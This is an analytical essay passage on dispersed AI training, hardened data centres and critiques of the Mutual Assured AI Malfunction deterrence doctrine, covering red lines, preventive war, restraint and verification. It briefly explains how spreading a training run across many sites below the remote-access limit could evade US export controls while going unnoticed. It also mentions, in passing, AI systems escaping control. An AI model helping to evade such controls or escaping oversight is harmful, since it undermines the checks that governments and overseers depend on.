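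Decoupled DiLoCo also lets training continue when part of the system fails. A central program combines updates from whichever groups of chips have sent them, gives more weight to groups that processed more data, and sends back the result without waiting for the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. The system used 88% of its capacity for useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop broken chips. Chips in a bombed building would not recover as the simulated ones did, but the remaining groups would continue training in the same way, each with a complete copy of the model.

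### What developers have demonstrated

In 2025, NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips in Chicago and northern Virginia. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a smaller training run by Google across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing internet connections between data centres can provide. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run over the public internet that anyone with suitable chips could join or leave.

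| Run | Parameters | Sites | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 340 billion | 2, about 1,000 km apart | Over 96% of single-site speed |
| Douillard | 12 billion | 4 US regions | Over 20 times as fast as conventional methods on such links |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time | Chips computing about 94.5% of the time |

All three runs were far below the frontier. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025. Covenant-72B's scores were broadly similar to those of Llama 2, a model of about the same size that Meta released in 2023. Epoch AI finds that internet training projects are growing about 20-fold a year, but doubts that they will gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

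Large companies have gone further with training across several sites, but have disclosed less about it. OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to *Multicluster training*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes a network of sites that all support one training job. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also mentions fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, which need much less communication between sites. A growing part of training consists of having a model attempt problems and scoring the results. Distant sites can generate those attempts almost independently. Prime Intellect, an American company, used more than 800 separate machines in this way.

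### China's national network

In December 2025 Chinese state media announced a network that supposedly lets the country's computing centres work as one. It has 55,000 kilometres of fibre and connects 40 cities. Liu Yunjie, the project's director, told the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* that the combined centres are 98% as efficient as a single centre, according to Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025).

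The figure is plausible, since NVIDIA reached 96% with two sites, but it is weak evidence about frontier training without the model's size, the number of chips and the distance between them. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), which the Chinese Academy of Engineering republished, describes the network as test infrastructure. In the headline result, the network took 1.6 hours to move data that would have taken 699 days over the ordinary internet, which demonstrates fast file transfer rather than training.

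A primary source from four months earlier makes more modest claims. Purple Mountain Laboratories, a research institute in Nanjing, wrote a white paper on training across regions (紫金山实验室, 2025) with a provincial institute for future networks. It calls such training a frontier research direction and gives the usual reason for pursuing it, which is that a single cluster of 100,000 chips would be hard to build and power. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and Li, 2026) claims the first production deployment of training across data centres. OpenAI's work on GPT-4.5 makes it doubtful that this was the first, but the paper suggests that Chinese engineers have moved beyond laboratory tests. If the national network works as described, it would help China use chips now scattered among many small centres, but would not give it more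 chips.

### Underground and defended data centres

Some data centres are already underground. One in Norway occupies a former mine, and Tencent has one in mountain tunnels in Guizhou. None is known to hold close to a gigawatt of AI chips, and there is no reliable public price for one that would. A rough estimate can start from Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, in which construction costs about $90 billion and the racks of chips cost $150 billion. If going underground doubled the construction cost, the total would rise by 38%, from $240 billion to $330 billion. If it tripled that cost, the total would rise by 75%.

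Digging time would probably be a bigger problem than money. China dug its plutonium plant near Chongqing for about 17 years and cancelled it in 1984, before it was finished. A modern data centre would take far less time, but a developer that waited even two years for a tunnel would lose about as much time as it could if an attacker continually destroyed 90% of its chips. The developer could avoid that delay by using surface sites in the meantime. Colossus 2's computing equipment draws more than 1.2 gigawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, so a buried site of that size would still need large cooling and power equipment at the surface.

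Air defences are quicker to install. A new Patriot battery with its missiles costs roughly $1 billion, about 3% as much as OpenAI's $32 billion site in Texas. One battery could stop a few drones or missiles but not a large attack, and armed forces already have too few batteries. Dispersal also makes air defence more expensive. One battery at each of Epoch AI's 23 sites would cost about $23 billion, almost a tenth of the cost of the whole project.

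Burying data centres or defending them with missiles would not stop a cyberattack or a disloyal employee. Dispersal may make these threats worse, because each new site adds staff, equipment and network links, and each extra copy of the model gives spies another chance to steal it.

### How much better algorithms can replace

Estimates of the yearly gains from better methods range from twofold to fiftyfold. These gains come from an industry with plenty of chips for experiments, so a country that had lost most of its chips would find new methods more slowly.

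The size of the slowdown depends on how far research relies on compute. By the square-root rule that Parrack's estimates implied, losing 90% of compute slows research to 32% of its former speed, so a threefold yearly gain would shrink to 3^0.32 ≈ 1.4-fold. The table shows how long better methods alone, with no new chips, would take to make up for a 90% loss.

| Yearly gain before the loss | Research unaffected | Research slowed to 32% |
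|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3.2 years |

The slowdown matters much less if a programme loses half its chips. At a threefold yearly gain, it would lengthen recovery from under eight months to 11.

The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic for a country that can learn from others. After an attack, Chinese developers could still read foreign papers and study published models, which takes few chips. The leading country would have less to copy, so its progress would depend more on its own experiments. While short of chips, neither country would gain much from ideas that, like the transformer, help mainly in large training runs.

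A developer's knowledge and saved model would probably survive an attack even without dispersal. Dispersed training protects the model further, because an attacker would have to destroy every site to erase the latest version.

### Protection against export controls

Dispersal and hardening do not replace chips that a country cannot buy, and hardening uses money that could have bought more chips. But training across sites can help a country use the chips it has. Google has trained a single model on two generations of its own chips, with results as good as those from identical chips. If Chinese developers could do the same with Huawei and Nvidia chips, they could use more of their mixed stock in one run, though this would be harder because the software differs.

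Low-communication methods could also weaken the American rule on remote access, which sets a limit of about 760 H100s in total across linked data centres. A training run like the one for Moonshot's K3, which used about 13,500 H100-equivalents, would need at least 18 sites just under the limit. Using those sites to train one model would be illegal, but officials would find links over ordinary internet lines harder to notice than dedicated fibre. Nobody has shown that these methods work for a model as large as K3, which has almost 40 times as many parameters as Covenant-72B.

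Better algorithms offer the most protection against export controls, because they let a country do more with every chip it still has. But they do not close the gap with a rival that has the same methods and more chips.

### Protection against physical attack

Dispersal is much more useful against missiles. If a project occupies one campus, a single successful attack can stop it. If it occupies 23 equal sites, the attacker has to destroy 21 of them to remove 90% of the chips, and the remaining sites can continue the same training run. A government could add to the effect by pooling the country's other chips. The sites in Epoch AI's example would each draw hundreds of megawatts, so satellites could still find them. A smaller project would be harder to see. A run like K3's would need about 27,000 Huawei chips, or about 3,400 at each of eight sites. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including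 cooling and other equipment, each site would use about 7 megawatts, like many ordinary data centres. Hiding the sites this way would frustrate an attacker, but it would also weaken deterrence, because a rival is less likely to be sure what it is threatening.

None of this protects the supply of new chips, which was the more damaging target in the simulation if the attack came early enough. Developers can divide a training run among dozens of buildings, but chip production is harder to disperse because there are few plants and new ones take too long to build. Even if China dispersed all its data centres, it would still depend on the factories of SMIC and CXMT.

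## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter, and when leaders might attack

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on each government believing that its rival would sabotage a bid for superintelligence. Several analysts doubt that governments would believe this, or that it would stop them if they did. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) applies a checklist from general deterrence theory. The state making the threat must be able to see when its rival crosses a line, and the rival must know where the line is. The threatened damage must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must believe that the threatening state is able and willing to inflict it.

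Hendrycks and Khoja answered the main critics in September 2025. Their most general reply is that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that a government afraid of a rival's superintelligence would be tempted to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

### Seeing the rival's progress

Arnold (2025) points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a government could misread its rival in two ways. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and order sabotage. They might also miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

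Arnold, a political scientist, gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. First, spies and satellites can find chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and use of data, which are much harder to detect. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Second, progress may come in bursts that are over before intelligence agencies understand them. Third, the work is spread across many laboratories, and the Chinese ones are probably harder to infiltrate than the American ones. Fourth, spying can cause further trouble, because an agent who can report a laboratory's progress can often steal its methods too.

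Even good intelligence produces many false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is running one. Intelligence agencies would spot 90% of dangerous projects, but would also raise the alarm over 10% of harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, about two-thirds of alarms would be false if the false-alarm rate were 10%. If inspections cut that rate to 1%, only 17% of alarms would be false. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore depends heavily on inspections.

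Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race. They think MAIM would at least give governments a reason to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to punish a rival for crossing the line, but would need inspections to know when the rival had crossed it. The state could instead threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but governments have good reason to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and add inspections later. This could work, but each side would have to rely on spies for the first years.

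The general reply is also only partly convincing. A frightened government might attack without any doctrine, but one that adopted MAIM would be more likely to act on a false alarm, because it would prepare the means of attack, choose a trigger and watch for it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an earlier warning, made with two RAND colleagues, of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

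In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate. She thinks faster development could therefore make the balance more stable. If she is right, a stalemate that postponed superintelligence would also prolong the most dangerous period.

### Recognising the red line

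AI improves in small steps, unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think the United States could use what strategists call "salami slicing", advancing towards superintelligence so gradually that China never has an obvious moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line. They say most forecasts put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. MIRI replies that some experts expect a much faster transition, and that a line so close to superintelligence leaves little room for error. It is also hard to forbid the ability to automate AI research without forbidding other abilities, since a model that is very good at programming is probably also useful for AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able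 to do, and its abilities can grow after training as people build better tools around it.

AI already does part of the research at leading laboratories, so a rival would have to decide how much automation to tolerate before attacking. METR thought Anthropic's progress might have sped up by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A Chinese intelligence agency would probably be less certain, and no speed-up in that range is an obvious reason to risk a war.

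Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. Delaney's review for IAPS notes, for example, that nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it expected no response. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because both sides know where NATO's airspace begins and are unsure only about the response. In AI, they would also be unsure what counts as crossing the line.

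MIRI would prefer earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering them in large data centres. Other states could monitor these much more easily, but the limits would delay some of the benefits of AI. The US and China already have very large data centres, so a state that drew such a line today would have to demand that its rival give up existing capacity, which is usually harder than persuading it not to build that capacity in the first place.

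### Doing enough damage

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They add that a state that had already reached superintelligence might be able to prevent the attack.

Milder sabotage is easier to carry out, but the damage is also easier to repair. MIRI notes that developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version of the model. MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects without stopping them.

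Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize the fragile supply of chips more, which they think a powerful state could block for months or years. In the simulation of attacks on compute, attacking the chip supply also did more damage, but only if the attack came early enough. Even extensive strikes caused delays of one to five years.

Whether that is enough depends on what the rival hopes to win. Suppose a project costs *C*, would succeed with probability *p* and would then be worth *V*. Sabotage would stop it with probability *s*. A government that considers only the average result gives up when

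*p*(1 − *s*)*V* < *C*.

If a project would succeed half the time without sabotage, and success is worth 100 times the project's cost, sabotage must work more than 98% of the time to deter it. If sabotage works 60% of the time, the government still expects a net gain of 19 times the project's cost. To deter it, the attacker would have to threaten further harm worth at least that much. MIRI expects MAIM to drift from threatening AI projects to threatening other things the rival values, with a much higher risk of escalation.

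Real leaders may be more cautious than the formula assumes. MIRI accepts that a government might not risk a huge investment, and possibly a war, on a project that would probably fail, even if the average outcome looked good. It also warns that fear of a rival could make leaders more willing to gamble than usual.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, that a government gains little by giving in because halting its project is essentially as bad for it as losing the project to sabotage. This is true if it halts alone. If its rival halts too, the government no longer has to fear coming second, which may be worth more to it than its own project. The objection is therefore weaker when the government making the threat also offers to halt its own project.

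### Risking nuclear war

Wildeford and Delaney's biggest doubt is whether anyone would dare to carry out the threat. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data centre would be far more serious. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If Washington expected this, it would ignore the threat. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

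Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They expect governments to adopt this view as they learn what superintelligence could do, much as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms do change, but a Chinese leader considering sabotage would need the Americans to have accepted the new norm too, and the Americans would have strong reasons to reject it.

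One of Hendrycks and Khoja's examples also weakens their argument. They cite the American threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks as evidence that a vague red line can deter. If that threat deters attacks on critical infrastructure, it could also deter China from attacking American data centres, which Washington might well count as critical.

A commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that stealing a rival's model is arguably a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. States already spy on each other constantly, so theft is unlikely to start a war and carries less risk than destroying the model. However, it would leave two countries with the dangerous model instead of one.

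Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War balance was stable because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would permanently threaten to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM should not be judged by the standards of nuclear deterrence. This is a fair answer to the objection that the two differ, but it does not show that a standing threat to strike first would be stable.

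Arnold describes how such a balance could fail if each side feared that the other was about to attack and so decided to attack first. This spiral would probably be weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a country that lost its data centres could still attack its rival's. China in particular would gain little by going first if the United States responded in kind. In RAND's game-theory model, though, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike made the contest less stable, and so did "wonder weapons" and repeated play.

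### Delaney's estimate

In his review for IAPS, Delaney put numbers on the argument for MAIM by dividing it into three premises:

1. China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This means that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. He gives this a 70% chance.
2. If so, China acts, and its attacks delay American AI by at least six months. He gives this 60%.
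3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives this 60% too.

Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%. The same figures also imply how often the argument fails at each step.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect disempowerment | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
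| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

The third row, a confrontation in which neither side gives way, may matter most. By Delaney's figures, it is two thirds as likely as the outcome MAIM is meant to produce. Most of the danger of nuclear war comes from such confrontations, though not every one would lead to war.

Delaney says he treats the premises as "largely independent", but multiplying their probabilities doesn't require independence if each figure already takes the earlier premises as given, which is how he defines them. Independence matters if he actually judged each premise on its own. The probability that all three hold could then be anything from 0 to 60%, because they might never all hold together, or might all hold whenever the least likely one does.

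Some links between the premises would raise the estimate. Delaney notes that China is more likely to attack if it expects the United States to yield. If China judges this well, the United States will yield more often when China does attack. Raising the last figure from 60% to 80% would bring the total to 34%. Other links would lower the estimate. If superintelligence looked decisive enough to frighten Beijing into attacking, it would also be harder for Washington to give up.

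The estimate also leaves out successful deterrence, the result that supporters of MAIM most want. If the United States held back because it expected Chinese attacks, no attack would take place, and the second premise would count as false.

The 70% figure is a forecast about future beliefs. According to Mazarr, most reports find that Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Delaney expects their awareness to grow as AI improves, but thinks Chinese officials may still struggle to take such speculative dangers seriously.

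### When leaders might attack

Political scientists have studied similar decisions for decades as the problem of preventive war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this work to AGI and considers three scenarios. RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) quotes its four main variables in *Import AI 430*, and the table applies them to AGI.

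| Variable | An attack is more likely if leaders believe that |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | AGI will bring decisive advantages quickly, and the first country to have it will keep them |
| How well an attack would work | The rival's project depends on a few vulnerable sites |
| What an attack would cost | They can avoid escalation to a general war |
| Whether conflict is inevitable | The rival will attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger |

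All four variables involve beliefs about the future. To see how they interact, suppose a leader regards conquest by a rival and nuclear war as equally bad. Let *b* be the probability that the rival's AGI would be decisive, *h* the probability that the rival would then use it for conquest, and *q* the probability that an attack would prevent that conquest. The attack reduces the chance of conquest by *b* × *h* × *q*, so it seems worthwhile only if its chance of starting a nuclear war is smaller.

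With *b* at 70%, *h* at 80% and *q* at 30%, the leader would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 17%. If the leader thought AGI had only a 10% chance of being decisive, the limit would fall to 2.4%. Two leaders with the same intelligence reports and weapons could therefore make opposite decisions. What an attack could achieve also matters, because one that would only delay the rival has a low *q* however frightened the leader is.

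Burdette and Demelash conclude that war over AGI is unlikely, since leaders would attack only if they were convinced of both the threat and the case for using force. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A plausible reason is that before AGI exists, leaders have to guess what it will do, whereas a state that already has it knows more and may also have better weapons.

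This finding fits poorly with MAIM, which predicts that the country that is behind will attack the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, it is more likely that the United States, once it has AGI, would attack a Chinese project that is catching up. Mutual threats would do little to prevent such an attack if the United States no longer feared retaliation.

Clark concludes that telling leaders how powerful AI may become lets them prepare but could also make them more willing to attack. The case for MAIM could have the same effect, because an official who accepts its claim that superintelligence would leave other states defenceless has a stronger motive for preventive war, even if they reject its advice on stability.

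### What games can show

War games offer some evidence about how people reason under these pressures. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations for officials, company leaders and researchers. In one scenario, described in *Infinite Potential*, participants discussed how China could endanger American security if it reached AGI before an American company. Their views on the advantage of being first influenced how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous, which is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on beliefs. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last.

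Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in Intelligence Rising, the series of games in which China often seized Taiwan's chip factories, governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The designers said concern about this had grown over time. These results fit MAIM's prediction about who attacks better than Burdette and Demelash's finding does.

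War games can reveal options that planners overlooked and show where two sides are likely to misunderstand each other. They cannot give the probability of an attack. Their designers decide in advance how powerful AI becomes and how well sabotage works, which are the main points in dispute. Players in games about AGI are also probably more likely than most officials to believe it is coming, and they face no real consequences for starting a war.

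### Credible restraint

The United States could also try to make other countries less afraid. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how it could convince them that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Convincing them would lower *h* in the calculation above. Lowering *h* from 80% to 40% would halve the risk of nuclear war that the leader would accept, from 17% to 8.4%. Partial reassurance could therefore be useful, and it would need to last only until the balance of power changed again.

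Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The first is that a promise made now may not bind a country that AI has since made far more powerful. The second is that governments and the people in them change, so a Chinese official who believes one American president might still fear the next.

Many ordinary ways of proving good intentions fail because a country with hostile plans would use them too. Suppose the United States gives up 5 units to send a signal, and avoiding an attack is worth 10. It would send the signal if its intentions were peaceful, but also if it planned to conquer its rivals and gain another 50, so rivals would learn nothing from the signal. A public promise has a similar weakness, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking one to an adversary, and foreign governments would have little power to do so.

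A deposit would work better. If the United States placed assets worth 60 in escrow and lost them only if it attacked, it would have no reason to attack for a gain of 50. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising signals, but warn that the gains from dominance could exceed any practical deposit.

They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want an AI system to behave. In the most ambitious version, American systems would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. Developers do not yet know how to make a model refuse reliably. The restrictions would also have to remain in place as each system helped build the next, and cover ordinary research that could lead to new weapons.

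Observation is an even harder problem for restraint than for MAIM, although restraint requires neither hundreds of successful strikes nor a willingness to risk war. China would need to confirm that the American systems it knew about were safe and that no secret ones existed. Company statements alone could not settle this, and government statements might be no more persuasive. Patell and Guest mention that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

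### Resilience

Other RAND analysts would rely less on changing a rival's mind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to get the United States through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it.

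Mazarr combines a similar plan with promises of restraint. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also disperse and protect its data centres, keep up with China in AI, and improve its intelligence gathering. It would prepare society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control. Both countries would then be more confident that they could survive a surprise and retaliate.

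Resilience avoids several of the difficulties with sabotage. A government can protect its power grid without knowing exactly how far its rival has progressed or agreeing on a red line with anyone. In the leader's calculation, resilience lowers *q* by making an attack less likely to work. It may also lower *b*, if better defences make a rival's AGI less decisive.

Resilience conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's advice to leave AI projects partly exposed. Mazarr's case for resilience depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither side faces a sudden defeat. If he is right, a country has time to adapt its defences. If AI instead took over its own development and made years of progress in a few months, defences designed for the previous generation might fail. Protection against a foreign attack would also not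 keep a country's own AI under control.

### Verified agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to halt dangerous AI development. It would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other.

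Limits on the scale of training have three advantages over MAIM. They give both sides a clearer red line than "fully automated research" does, inspectors with permission to enter a data centre can learn more than spies, and each government benefits from holding back because its rival has to stop too. But dispersed training and better algorithms would make the limits harder to police, and each side would still have to be confident that the other had no secret site.

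The harder problem is how to respond to a violation. Members could start with sanctions, but if those failed, they would have to either accept the breach or use force. They would face the same doubts about how much damage an attack could do and whether it would start a nuclear war. They would at least have better evidence, and probably more countries on their side, than a state acting alone on a report from its spies. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could enforce such an agreement by threatening sabotage, so MAIM and a treaty could be used together.

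*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) considers what the two governments might do after Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026. They agreed that month to a dialogue on AI, which gives them somewhere to discuss red lines. Letting foreign inspectors into the data centres of OpenAI or Huawei would be a much larger step, and each government would have to weigh the risk that the inspectors would also learn how to build a better model.
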